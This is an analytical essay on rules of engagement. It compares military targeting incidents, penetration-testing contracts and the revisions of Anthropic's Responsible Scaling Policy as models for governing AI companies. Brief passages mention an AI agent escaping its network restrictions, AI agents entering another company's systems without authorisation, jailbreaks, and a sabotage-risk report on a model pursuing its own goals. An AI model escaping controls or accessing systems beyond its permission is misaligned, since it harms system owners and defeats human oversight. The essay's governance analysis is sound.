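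Practical drift explains well how a disaster can happen without anyone deciding to abandon the rules. It is less useful as a warning, because nearly every organisation takes shortcuts. Most shortcuts do no harm, and some improve on a bad rule. The theory also makes it hard to assign blame. The Air Force court-martialled only one officer, a captain from the radar plane, and the court acquitted him.

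An AI company could drift in the same way. Suppose its policy requires a security review before staff use a new model internally, but one team starts doing the review afterwards because earlier models all passed. The team testing the model may still assume the review has happened. An inspector who read only the policy would miss this, so inspectors would also have to check the dates of the reviews.

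### Training or longer texts

In his 1994 thesis, Martins, then an Army major, argued that the Army relied too much on what he called a "legislative" model, in which authorities write rules and expect soldiers to interpret and obey them as citizens obey laws. He thought soldiers under fire cannot do this well and instead follow the principles that "repetitive or potent experiences have etched into their minds".

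One of Martins's examples is James Mowris, an American soldier in Somalia. In February 1993 Mowris's platoon was searching a village for weapons when the platoon leader ordered his men to chase two fleeing Somalis. The platoon leader and a sergeant fired warning shots into the air. Mowris killed one of the Somalis with what he later said was a warning shot into the ground. A court martial convicted him of negligent homicide, but a senior officer later set the conviction aside. Martins found from the trial record that the platoon had neither understood the written rules nor trained on them.

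Martins proposed that every soldier learn a few permanent rules and practise them in realistic scenarios. Commanders could use a standard format to add rules for a particular mission. He summarised the permanent rules with the acronym RAMP: return fire with aimed fire, anticipate attack, measure the amount of force, and protect only human life and designated property with deadly force.

The naval cases suggest that training has limits too. The Vincennes carried out three exercises on the rules of engagement in May 1988, less than two months before it shot down the airliner. In another exercise that month, its crew had to distinguish attacking aircraft from ordinary air traffic near a base in the Philippines. Repeated practice against attacks may also make a crew quicker to see an attack where there is none.

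The U.S. Marine Corps' *US Marines In Lebanon 1982-1984* describes how a contingent in Beirut in early 1983 also drilled repeatedly on its rules and held "what if" sessions. A different contingent was at the airport in October, so this does not show that the sentries were well trained. Even if they were, practice on rules that did not deal with truck bombs would probably not have helped them much.

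Martins might reply that a warship's operations room is a poor test of a theory about individual soldiers on land. That is fair, but it also limits how far his argument applies to AI companies, whose staff usually have hours or days to decide whether to continue a training run and so can consult a longer text and ask for advice. Rehearsal matters more for rare emergencies, such as when an AI agent has escaped its network restrictions and the person on duty needs to know how to shut it down without first reading the policy.

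Written rules also make it easier to hold people responsible. Outsiders can compare a company's conduct with a published rule, but they cannot easily find out what its staff absorbed in training. The court martial that convicted Mowris complained that his superiors had not stated the rules clearly to the soldiers. Better training would have helped, but the instructors would still have needed a clear rule to teach.

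## How compliance is checked: Afghanistan from 2009 to 2015 and the 2026 Minab school strike

Most of the people who check whether American troops have obeyed their rules of engagement work for the commander of the operation or for his superiors. They understand military operations and can reach the evidence quickly, but they depend on leaders who may not want to know the answer. Since 2025 the defense secretary has argued that the rules and the checks had become too strict, so recent events show how well the checks work without his support.

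### Checks inside the chain of command

Pentagon policy requires service members to report credible information about a possible breach of the law of war, normally to their own commander. They may also report it to the military police, a judge advocate or an inspector general. Some breaches of the rules of engagement do not violate the law of war, but an incident that harms civilians usually raises questions under both.

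A commander then appoints an officer to investigate. In the Army, this officer collects statements and records, writes findings and recommends what to do, and a judge advocate reviews the result. The commander can accept, change or reject the findings, and more senior officials can overrule the commander, as they did over the letter of censure after the Vincennes incident.

A federal statute forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with judge advocates' independent legal advice, but commanders do not have to follow that advice. NBC News reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at US Southern Command had doubted the legality of American strikes on suspected drug boats. More senior officials overruled him, and the strikes went ahead.

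The inspectors general of the Army, Navy and Air Force answer to the leaders of their own services. The Pentagon's inspector general has more protection, because a statute makes the office independent and requires it to report to Congress. But the president can dismiss the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025, along with inspectors general at more than a dozen other agencies.

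For lesser breaches, a commander can reprimand people, retrain them or remove them from their posts. Disobeying a lawful order is a crime under military law, and a court martial can impose up to two years' confinement for violating a general order. If someone has died, prosecutors tend to charge murder or another homicide offence instead. Commanders used to decide whether to prosecute, but since the end of 2023 independent military prosecutors have made that decision for murder, manslaughter, sexual assault and some other crimes.

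The case of Clint Lorance, an Army lieutenant, went through most of this process. In July 2012 Lorance ordered his soldiers in Afghanistan to fire on three men with a motorcycle, and they killed two. Members of his platoon reported him and testified against him, and in 2013 a court-martial convicted him of murder and sentenced him to 20 years. Trump pardoned him in November 2019. Pete Hegseth, then a television presenter and now the defense secretary, had campaigned for the pardon.

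### The 2009 tactical directive

Investigations and trials deal with individual incidents. Finding out whether tighter rules change what a whole force does requires counting the results over several years, as both the United Nations and the military did in Afghanistan.

In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, issued a tactical directive that limited air strikes and artillery fire against houses. It narrowed how troops could use the authority they already had under their rules of engagement. Two months earlier, American aircraft had killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai. McChrystal warned against "the trap of winning tactical victories – but suffering strategic defeats". The published version omitted the exact conditions for a strike, which remained secret. It said commanders could still act in self-defence to protect their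 troops when they had no other option.

The UN mission in Afghanistan published the civilian death counts below in its annual reports. The US Air Force published the number of weapons that aircraft released.

| | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed in air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians killed by Afghan government and international forces, by any means | 828 | 596 | 440 |
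| Civilians killed by all sides | 2,118 | 2,412 | 2,777 |
| Weapons released by aircraft (approximate) | 5,050 | 4,200 | 5,100 |

Civilian deaths from air attacks fell by more than two thirds between 2008 and 2010, although aircraft released about as many weapons in both years. The rate fell from about one death for every nine weapons to one for every thirty. The force seems to have chosen its targets more carefully, which is roughly what the directive demanded. Total civilian deaths kept rising because the insurgents, whom the directive did not bind, killed more people each year.

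Several other things changed over the same period. The number of American troops roughly tripled, which gave commanders more alternatives to air strikes. McChrystal's predecessor, General David McKiernan, had already issued a tactical directive in 2008, and the force had set up a cell to track civilian casualties that August. A few incidents also have a large effect on the yearly totals. The UN attributed about 90 of the 2008 deaths to one operation in the village of Azizabad. McChrystal's directive probably deserves a good part of the credit, but the yearly counts are not enough to separate its effect from those of the tracking, the extra troops and the commanding general's evident interest.

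The directive did not stop every bad strike either. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American jets against two stolen fuel tankers stuck in a river near Kunduz. He told the pilots that his troops were in contact with the enemy, which they were not. The bombs killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors dropped the case against Klein in 2010, and he later became a general.

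Many soldiers complained that the directive put them at risk. Their strongest evidence was the battle of Ganjgal, also in September 2009, where insurgents ambushed Afghan troops and their American advisers. Officers at a nearby command post refused repeated requests for artillery, and three Marines and a Navy medic died in the village. An Army investigation blamed poor leadership at the command post rather than the directive, and two officers received reprimands. That finding is fair to the directive, which allowed fire in self-defence. But an officer who has just heard his general demand fewer civilian deaths may well refuse a request that the directive allows.

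American deaths in Afghanistan rose from about 155 in 2008 to about 500 in 2010. The number of troops also roughly tripled, so the rise is weak evidence for or against the directive. Larry Lewis, an analyst who studied civilian casualties for the military's Joint Staff, concluded in *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that the force had reduced civilian deaths without apparent harm to its mission or its own troops.

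General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010 and issued a revised directive that August. It was stricter in requiring the commander approving a strike to determine first that no civilians were present, with two secret exceptions concerning the risk to troops. Petraeus also wrote that subordinate commanders "are not authorized to further restrict this guidance without my approval". This dealt with the problem at Ganjgal by stopping each level of command from adding its own margin of caution.

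### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, during a battle for Kunduz, an American gunship fired on a hospital for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran the hospital and had sent its coordinates to US forces days before. The hospital was on the military's list of places that aircraft must not strike.

US Central Command released a redacted investigation report of more than 3,000 pages in April 2016. Afghan troops had asked for an attack on a different building, which the Taliban were using. The gunship had taken off early, without a full briefing or the no-strike list, and its data link then failed. When the crew entered the coordinates of the intended target, their equipment pointed them to an empty field. They looked for a building that matched the description and settled on the hospital, several hundred metres away.

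Headquarters could still have checked the target against the no-strike list. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates there about a minute before firing, but nobody noticed that they matched an entry on the list. MSF staff telephoned the military during the attack, but the gunship kept firing.

The Kunduz investigators found that some of those involved had broken both the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. Neither the commander on the ground nor the aircrew had taken proper steps to confirm that the building was a military target. The Navy had cleared the captain of the Vincennes because his crew's reports justified his mistaken belief. In Kunduz, the investigators judged whether people had made enough effort when forming their belief, which is a better test because otherwise a unit could stay within the rules by not checking very hard.

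The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, formal counselling and retraining, but nobody faced a court martial. General Joseph Votel, the head of Central Command, said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had hit the hospital intentionally.

Within days of the attack, MSF had called for an independent inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body created under a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. MSF argued that it could not rely on an investigation by one of the parties to the conflict. The American account had changed several times in the first few days. But the commission needs the consent of the states involved, and neither the United States nor Afghanistan gave it. MSF later said that the punishments were too light for the harm.

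The internal investigation was better than its critics had reason to expect. The commander in Afghanistan, General John Campbell, brought in generals from outside his command to run it, gave a public summary in under eight weeks, and admitted that the attack was a mistake. The report describes the failures in unflattering detail. But the military was investigating itself, and it chose the investigators, decided what to redact from the report and set the penalties. Outsiders had to take the most important finding, that nobody knew the building was a hospital, largely on trust.

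### Hegseth's case for freer commanders

Hegseth objected to restrictive rules long before he took office. In his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*, he describes a briefing in Iraq at which a judge advocate told his platoon not to shoot a man carrying a rocket launcher unless he aimed it at them. Hegseth told his men to ignore the advice. If the lawyer did say that, it was stricter than the usual test of hostile intent, under which aiming a weapon is only one possible sign.

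He argues that soldiers who expect an investigation hesitate, and that hesitation gets them killed. He also thinks the commander on the spot usually knows more than a distant headquarters. In February 2025 CBS News reported that he had given commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside recognised war zones. In his speech to generals and admirals that September, he rejected "stupid rules of engagement" and promised "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". He also announced an overhaul of the inspector general system, which he said people had used as a weapon against officers.

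Some evidence, including Ganjgal, supports the complaint about hesitation. But the complaint applies much more to troops under fire than to planned strikes, where the people choosing targets are in no immediate danger and usually have time to check. Hegseth's cuts fell mainly on offices that helped with planned strikes.

Those offices came from a plan that the Pentagon adopted in 2022, after its mistaken drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. ProPublica interviewed Bryant, a former senior adviser at the new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, who had worked under a veteran targeter and former UN war crimes investigator. The government forced Bryant out in the spring of 2025 and dissolved the civilian protection mission. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting that cuts across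 the department removed about 90% of the staff who worked on civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one.

Congress had written the centre into law, and that legal duty still stood, but hardly anyone remained to carry it out. The 2022 plan was supposed to take full effect by the end of 2025. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the Pentagon's inspector general had found that the department had fully implemented none of the plan's 11 objectives by the end of the 2025 fiscal year.

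Hegseth's critics reply that care over civilians is part of hitting the right target, since a missile that destroys a school instead of a naval base leaves the base intact. McChrystal and Petraeus were willing to kill insurgents, but they had concluded that civilian deaths made their war harder to win. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (Condra, Felter and colleagues, 2010) found some evidence for this. After a typical incident in which coalition forces killed Afghan civilians, an average-sized district saw about six additional violent incidents over the next six weeks.

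### The Minab school, 2026

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood next to a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the school during lessons.

Counts of the dead differ. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) gives the Minab prosecutor's final figure as 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted 157, of whom 123 were children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. By any of these counts, Minab was the deadliest American strike on civilians since the 1991 bombing of a Baghdad shelter, which killed more than 400.

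The Pentagon has confirmed very little, so most of what is known comes from officials who spoke to reporters without giving their names. The broad outline emerged quickly:

- **5 March:** Reuters reports that an initial military inquiry has found US forces probably responsible.
- **11 March:** The New York Times reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency had labelled the school a military target when it passed the information to Central Command. The Nightly's *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* carries the article.
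- **April:** A general from outside Central Command submits the findings of a fuller investigation to Central Command.
- **May:** Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, tells Congress that the investigation is "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base.
- **September:** Bloomberg reports the main findings.
- **15 October:** Bloomberg reports that Hegseth's advisers have told staff to hold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November, at the earliest.

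According to Bloomberg's September report, as Erfan summarises it, the investigators found several failures that made each other worse. American databases still listed the school as part of the military compound, although walls had separated the two by 2017. A satellite image from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. One analyst noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database.

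The speed of the campaign made the old error more dangerous. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staff used Maven, an AI targeting system built by Palantir, to complete work on target lists in minutes instead of hours. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site. Some staff at Central Command apparently expected Maven to detect that the intelligence was out of date, but it did not. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that checks for stale or inconsistent intelligence.

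An earlier CNN report puts more of the blame on people. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites three CNN sources, who said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that commanders ignored them for "expediency". The two accounts could both be true if these were general warnings about old data, or came from a different system. But if CNN's sources are right, blaming overreliance on AI understates the responsibility of the people who dismissed the warnings.

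Looser rules of engagement may have had little to do with the strike. The database described the school as part of an enemy base, so an officer applying fairly strict rules could still have approved the strike. A rule like Petraeus's, which required the commander to determine that no civilians were present, might have made someone look at a recent picture. The database error predated Hegseth's cuts. Even the full team of ten could have missed one building among 1,000 targets, but the cuts removed people whose job was to look for this kind of mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of armed conflict requires whatever the rules of engagement allow.

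### Whether the checks survived

The early stages of checking worked at Minab much as they had at Kunduz. Some officials knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The Pentagon opened an investigation within two weeks and assigned it to a general from outside the responsible command, who submitted findings in about two months.

The process then slowed down. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays another CNN report, Defense Intelligence Agency analysts normally review all the available evidence after any notable strike to establish what happened and how it affected the wider operation. By early July nobody had ordered this review. Central Command had also "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a few officers could read them. Commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not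 learn from the mistake.

CNN's sources gave different reasons for the delay. One said that the review could not take place at the same time as the independent investigation. A defence official said that Central Command needed longer because the mistakes went back years. Another source said that the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency carried out the same kind of review after American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. Its conclusions undermined Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. The first two reasons could account for a few months of delay, but they do not explain why advisers would tie publication to an election.

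The military published its investigation of the Kunduz attack just under seven months after it happened. When Bloomberg reported on Minab in October, more than seven months had passed since the strike without even an official summary. The Jerusalem Post reports that the BBC made a similar comparison earlier in the year and found that the Pentagon had released more detail, and released it sooner, after Kunduz, the Kabul drone strike and the Baghdad shelter bombing than it had after Minab.

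Trump first said that Iran had hit the school. On 24 June, more than three months after the military's initial inquiry had pointed to American forces, he said "I don't think it was us". An officer who approved the release of the report would be publicly contradicting the president. Just Security quotes a retired service member who said that the atmosphere in a command influences which incidents its commander thinks worth investigating. That seems likely to explain why, as Cooper told senators in May, there was only one active civilian casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions. The Intercept later quoted an official who expected hundreds of cases from Iran and wondered how the one remaining specialist would get through them.

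Congress repeatedly asked for information and got very little. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that in July more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week. They asked for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent another such strike. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. In September Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, filed a resolution citing the school strike to impeach Hegseth.

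Congress has more leverage through money than through letters. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the Minab investigation, according to Amnesty International USA. He would also have to release two investigations in Yemen and the unedited videos of the boat strikes. In the previous year's defence act, Congress had already used his travel budget to demand boat strike videos, which suggests the threat does not always work.

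The UN mission was the only official investigator outside American control. In September it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. According to Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, the mission concluded that US forces had aimed at the school, and rejected the idea that missiles meant for the naval base had hit it by accident. It identified the crime as an indiscriminate attack, which does not require an intention to kill children, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission judged careless targeting more harshly than Votel did after Kunduz. But it could not visit the site, and the US government did not answer its three letters. The State Department said the mission's report was not credible.

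So some of the checking still worked without support from above. Investigators still found out what went wrong, the inspector general still criticised the department, and officials still talked to reporters. But the other stages depended on Hegseth and his senior commanders, who had not published the findings by mid-October, and there was no public sign that they had punished anyone or told the rest of the force what to change.

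An AI company that investigates its own safety incidents would have the same weakness, because its executives could delay or withhold an embarrassing report. It could reduce the risk by committing in advance to a publication date and by sending the findings to an outside body and the chief executive at the same time. Neither step would help much if the executives could cancel it after an incident, so someone else would have to hold the power to change these commitments.

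## Rules of engagement outside the military: contracts for security testing

Computer security firms already work under private documents called rules of engagement, which they cannot change on their own. A client hires a firm to run a penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers to find weaknesses in a computer system or a building. The client would normally forbid much of what the testers do, so the client and the firm agree in writing beforehand on what the testers may do and where they must stop.

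*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) sets out what rules of engagement for a security test should contain. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, published it as SP 800-115 for federal agencies. The guide is still in use, and a US government template for buying penetration tests, GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, lists it among its reference documents. Private firms don't have to follow the guide, so their rules are binding because of the agreement that contains them.

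### What the document contains

The guide defines rules of engagement as detailed guidelines and constraints that give a test team "authority to conduct defined activities without the need for additional permissions". Its template covers:

- the systems the team may test, identified by network address or name, and an "exclude list" of systems it must leave alone
- the activities and tools that the client permits, and the activities it forbids
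- the dates and hours of the test, and the places the testers will work from
- the names of the testers and of the people to contact at the client
- how the testers will store, send and destroy the data they collect
- what should make them stop, and how they get permission to start again
- signatures from the leader of the test team and the client's senior management

Scarfone and colleagues want prohibitions written in a way that "leaves no room for interpretation". If a client considers its payroll database too important to risk, for instance, the exclude list should give the database's name and address. The rules on data matter because test results list the client's weaknesses, which a criminal could use.

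Under the guide, testers who cause an incident or find a real intruder in the network should stop testing the affected systems until the client has dealt with the problem and approved a restart. The document should name the person who can give that approval, much as a retained rule names the commander who must approve its use.

Testers may depart from the rules only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed the rules or whoever is in command. They should also log the time, tool and commands used for each test. The client can then check the log against the rules, and the testers can use it to defend themselves if someone blames them for a system failure.

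The guide does not directly address whether testers may do things that the rules of engagement don't mention. But the testers' authority covers only "defined activities", so anything else presumably needs permission, as it does under the Sanremo Handbook. If a system is on neither the permitted list nor the exclude list, a sensible tester would leave it alone and ask.

### Why testers keep to it

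The rules normally form part of a contract, so a firm that breaks them can face a lawsuit and lose customers. Criminal law is a bigger threat. US federal law makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation, and state laws punish people who enter buildings without permission. A penetration tester does many of the same things as a criminal. The main legal difference is the owner's consent, so a tester who exceeds it may be committing a crime. *A Message of Support*, a post by the security firm TrustedSec, warns that breaking into the wrong building "may have legal implications".

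This makes the rules unusually strong for a private document. The client can rely on the state's police and courts to enforce them. Testers also want clear rules for their own sake, since the document may be all that keeps them out of jail. It protects them only if the signer had the right to give permission.

### The Dallas County Courthouse

In 2019 the Iowa Judicial Branch hired the Colorado firm Coalfire to test its security. The contract was worth $75,000, the Associated Press (2019) reported, and it covered buildings as well as computers. Two Coalfire employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, tested the buildings.

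The fullest account of what happened is *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, which DeMercurio and Wynn (2026) filed in their later lawsuit. It gives only their side, but it relies heavily on video from the officers' body cameras.

The tests were to run from 8 to 13 September. The court administration did not want local police to know about them in advance, so the testers carried a letter of authorisation, signed by court officials, to show to anyone who stopped them. They first got into the Judicial Branch Building in Des Moines and left a business card. On the morning of 10 September a court employee congratulated them on getting in undetected.

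That night they went to the Dallas County Courthouse in the town of Adel. They got in, set off the alarm and waited for the police. Six officers came and read the letter, and a sergeant phoned one of the officials who had signed it. The official said he thought the letter covered the situation. Meanwhile the officers chatted with the testers about their work. At 12:54 am a deputy told the testers that they were free to leave, but they stayed to answer more questions.

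The county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived two minutes later. He told the testers that the courthouse belonged to the county and not to the courts. He asked an officer to take them into custody less than a minute after he began talking to them.

DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail, accused of burglary and possessing burglar's tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. She later said that nobody had told her the courts had hired them, and that she would have considered releasing them without bail if she had known. According to their joint statement on the settlement with Dallas County (De Mercurio and Wynn, 2026), they faced up to seven years in prison. In October the charges were reduced to trespass. The county attorney dismissed those charges too in January 2020, after talks with Coalfire and the sheriff (Coalfire, 2020).

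### Where the documents conflicted

The agreement consisted of at least five documents, including a master agreement, a service order, the rules of engagement and the letter. The state published redacted copies, according to Security Boulevard's *The Beans, Shall We Say, Have Been Spilt* (2019). The table compares the testers' reading with the objections of the sheriff and court officials, who gave evidence at a state senate hearing in October 2019, summarised in the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019).

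| | The testers' reading | The objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Physical tests could take place "during the day and evening" | Another clause set the hours at 6 am to 6 pm, and court officials knew of no request to test outside them |
| Method | The rules of engagement allowed lockpicking | Court officials expected it only in secure areas under their control, and the sheriff said the letter did not allow forcing doors open |
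| Place | The documents named the Dallas County Courthouse | The courts did not control the building |

Neither side's reading of the permitted hours is fully convincing. Half past midnight is late to count as "evening", but the clause gave the hours in Mountain time, which Colorado uses and Iowa does not, so whoever wrote it probably did not think carefully about Iowa. Coalfire had drafted the contract from the documents for a similar job in 2015, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. Scarfone and colleagues recommend involving lawyers in every intrusive test.

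The evidence about what the court's technology staff wanted favors the testers. One official who signed the letter supported them on the phone that night, and a colleague had already congratulated them on entering another building. The leaders of the Judicial Branch told senators that they had not expected anyone to enter buildings after business hours. Both accounts could be honest if the staff who arranged the test had not explained it properly to their superiors. The Associated Press reported in October 2019 that an outside law firm hired by the Iowa Supreme Court had concluded that the contract was ambiguous and management inadequate.

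### Who had the right to give permission

Clearer wording would probably not have prevented the arrests. Leonard said on camera that he made them because the building belonged to the county, and he raised his arguments about hours and tools later. In his view, the Judicial Branch was the wrong body to set the rules, however well it drafted them.

He had a reasonable argument, though jailing the testers was a poor way to make it. County offices shared the courthouse and his department was responsible for its security, but nobody had told the county about the test. The test was also a safety risk, because deputies who answer an alarm at night expect to find criminals. The sheriff of neighbouring Polk County, whose buildings the testers had also entered, told senators that his office would normally hear about a test in advance to avoid the risk of someone being hurt. He also reported damage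 to the buildings.

The courts also had some claim to control of the Dallas County building. They used it without paying rent, and a judge chaired the committee on its security. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court had banned weapons from the public areas of every courthouse in the state, but control over weapons does not obviously include the right to let strangers in at night. The Iowa State Association of Counties' *Guidelines for Courthouse and Public Building Security* (2016) recommended that counties and courts run security through joint committees, but the guidelines were not legally binding. In 2015 the courts had told Coalfire that they did not control the courthouses, but nobody seems to have repeated this in 2019.

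The NIST guide deals with almost the same problem in computer networks. If part of a client's system sits on someone else's network, the owner of that network usually has to consent in writing too. Under the same rule, a senior county official would also have had to sign for the courthouse test. The sheriff could have known about the test without telling his deputies, so it would still have been realistic. If the county had refused, the testers would not have entered the courthouse.

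DeMercurio and Wynn sued Dallas County and Leonard for wrongful arrest and defamation, and in January 2026 the defendants agreed to pay them $600,000. Their lawyer confirmed the sum in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* (Diaz, 2026), and Slashdot's *County Pays $600,000 To Pentesters It Arrested For Assessing Courthouse Security* quotes an Ars Technica report with the same figure. The two men said the settlement confirmed that the courts had authorised their work. The settlement suggests that the county doubted it would win at trial, but no court ruled on who could authorise a test of the building.

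Diaz called the affair a "turf war" between the sheriff and the Judicial Branch. He added that state law made the Judicial Branch immune, so the testers could not hold it to account in court. The Judicial Branch therefore escaped most of the consequences when its permission failed to protect the two testers, who went to jail.

In response, Iowa's chief justice ordered that a lawyer must review future testing contracts, according to KGLO's *New rules for cybersecurity tests after controversial courthouse break-ins*, and the state's high court barred break-in tests of this kind. Legal review was overdue, but the ban takes away a good way of discovering how easy the courts' buildings are to enter. The testers had got into every building they tried, often easily.

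### What an AI developer lacks

An AI company can write rules for its own staff, and two companies can bind each other by contract, but they cannot give permission on behalf of outsiders. For example, when OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, no approval inside OpenAI could have authorised the access.

An industry body would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. If the leading developers agreed among themselves how much risk of a major cyberattack was acceptable when they released a model, most of the people who would suffer from the attack would not have signed the agreement. A government has a much better claim to make that decision, but only for its own population.

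Rules are also easier to write for security testing than for AI development. The client wants limits because its own systems could fail if the testers go too far, and it can refuse to sign until it is satisfied. A developer that writes its own safety framework both sets the limits and is bound by them. The Iowa tests were to last six days, whereas a developer's rules have to cover months of training and then however long people use the model, while competitors keep releasing new models. Testers can also look up whether a network address is on the list, but whether a model has crossed a capability threshold can depend on who tests it and how hard they try.

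The criminal law would not help much either. Penetration testers need permission because the systems belong to somebody else, and they lose the protection of that permission when they go beyond their rules. A developer trains its own model on computers that it owns or rents, so it needs no permission and has none to lose if it goes beyond its own policy. A legislature could change this by making it illegal to train or release certain models without authorisation. The conditions of that authorisation would then bind a developer much as rules of engagement bind a tester.

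## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from a frontier developer. The company has since issued eight more versions, five of them in 2026, and keeps a public log of the changes. Because Anthropic can rewrite the rules that bind it, the log is a good record of how such rules change.

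### Safety levels and the promise to pause

The first version sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers. Anthropic classified its models at the time as ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

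The policy also contained an if-then commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic put this a little less directly, writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

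The early rules required Anthropic to test its models every three months and leave a sixfold margin in computing power, so that the company would have warning well before a larger model became dangerous.

Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment on safeguards but loosened much of this detail. It dropped the sixfold margin and extended the testing interval to six months, or a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with the efficiency of the training method. Staff no longer had to use tests chosen in advance, but they had to argue that a model was still far enough from each capability threshold.

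At the same time, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the first version in four ways:

- It finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It replaced some tests of how well a model works on its own, although the policy arguably had to be amended first.
- It left some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of its tests, so the model might have looked weaker than it was.
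- It did not design the tests in one area to provide the sixfold margin.

Anthropic judged that the risk from all four lapses was minimal. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have noticed a three-day delay. But version 2.0 relaxed or clarified the rule behind three of the four, so the main consequence of breaking the rules was that they became easier to follow. One of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility, which may well have been right, because the three-month deadline had forced staff to rush their tests.

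### The third safety level

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to define the tests for each AI Safety Level (ASL) before it built models at the level below. Anthropic dropped this commitment as too complicated. The change came in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, shortly before the company first used ASL-3.

Version 2.2 followed on 14 May and amended a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard, which protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Until then, the only insiders outside the standard's scope were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4.

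Anthropic explained that it was worried about large numbers of people getting unrestricted help with weapons, and that insiders mattered little to this danger. It thought customers were more likely to get such help through a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's restrictions, than through a stolen copy of the model.

Holden Karnofsky helped devise policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and later joined Anthropic to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he gives as a further reason that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought it had to protect the weights even from sophisticated employees with authorised access, which he considers unrealistic in the time available.

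Under the footnote's old wording, Anthropic might have had to delay the model or break its policy. The new wording may be the better rule, but a security standard puts little pressure on a company that can narrow it the week before it applies.

Anthropic activated the stronger safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from its model was low. It had not shown that the model was dangerous. According to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high more than nine months later, after a randomised trial.

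He also thinks the policy produced safeguards that Anthropic would not otherwise have had. The best example is its classifiers, separate AI programs that screen prompts and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate to build the classifiers into the product, keep their costs down, deal with customers they wrongly blocked and decide who could have an exemption. A published commitment gave the staff who wanted the classifiers a way to insist on that cooperation.

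### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level at which the policy required a written case about the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. But it admitted that ruling out that a model had reached this level was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised when it launched an earlier model.

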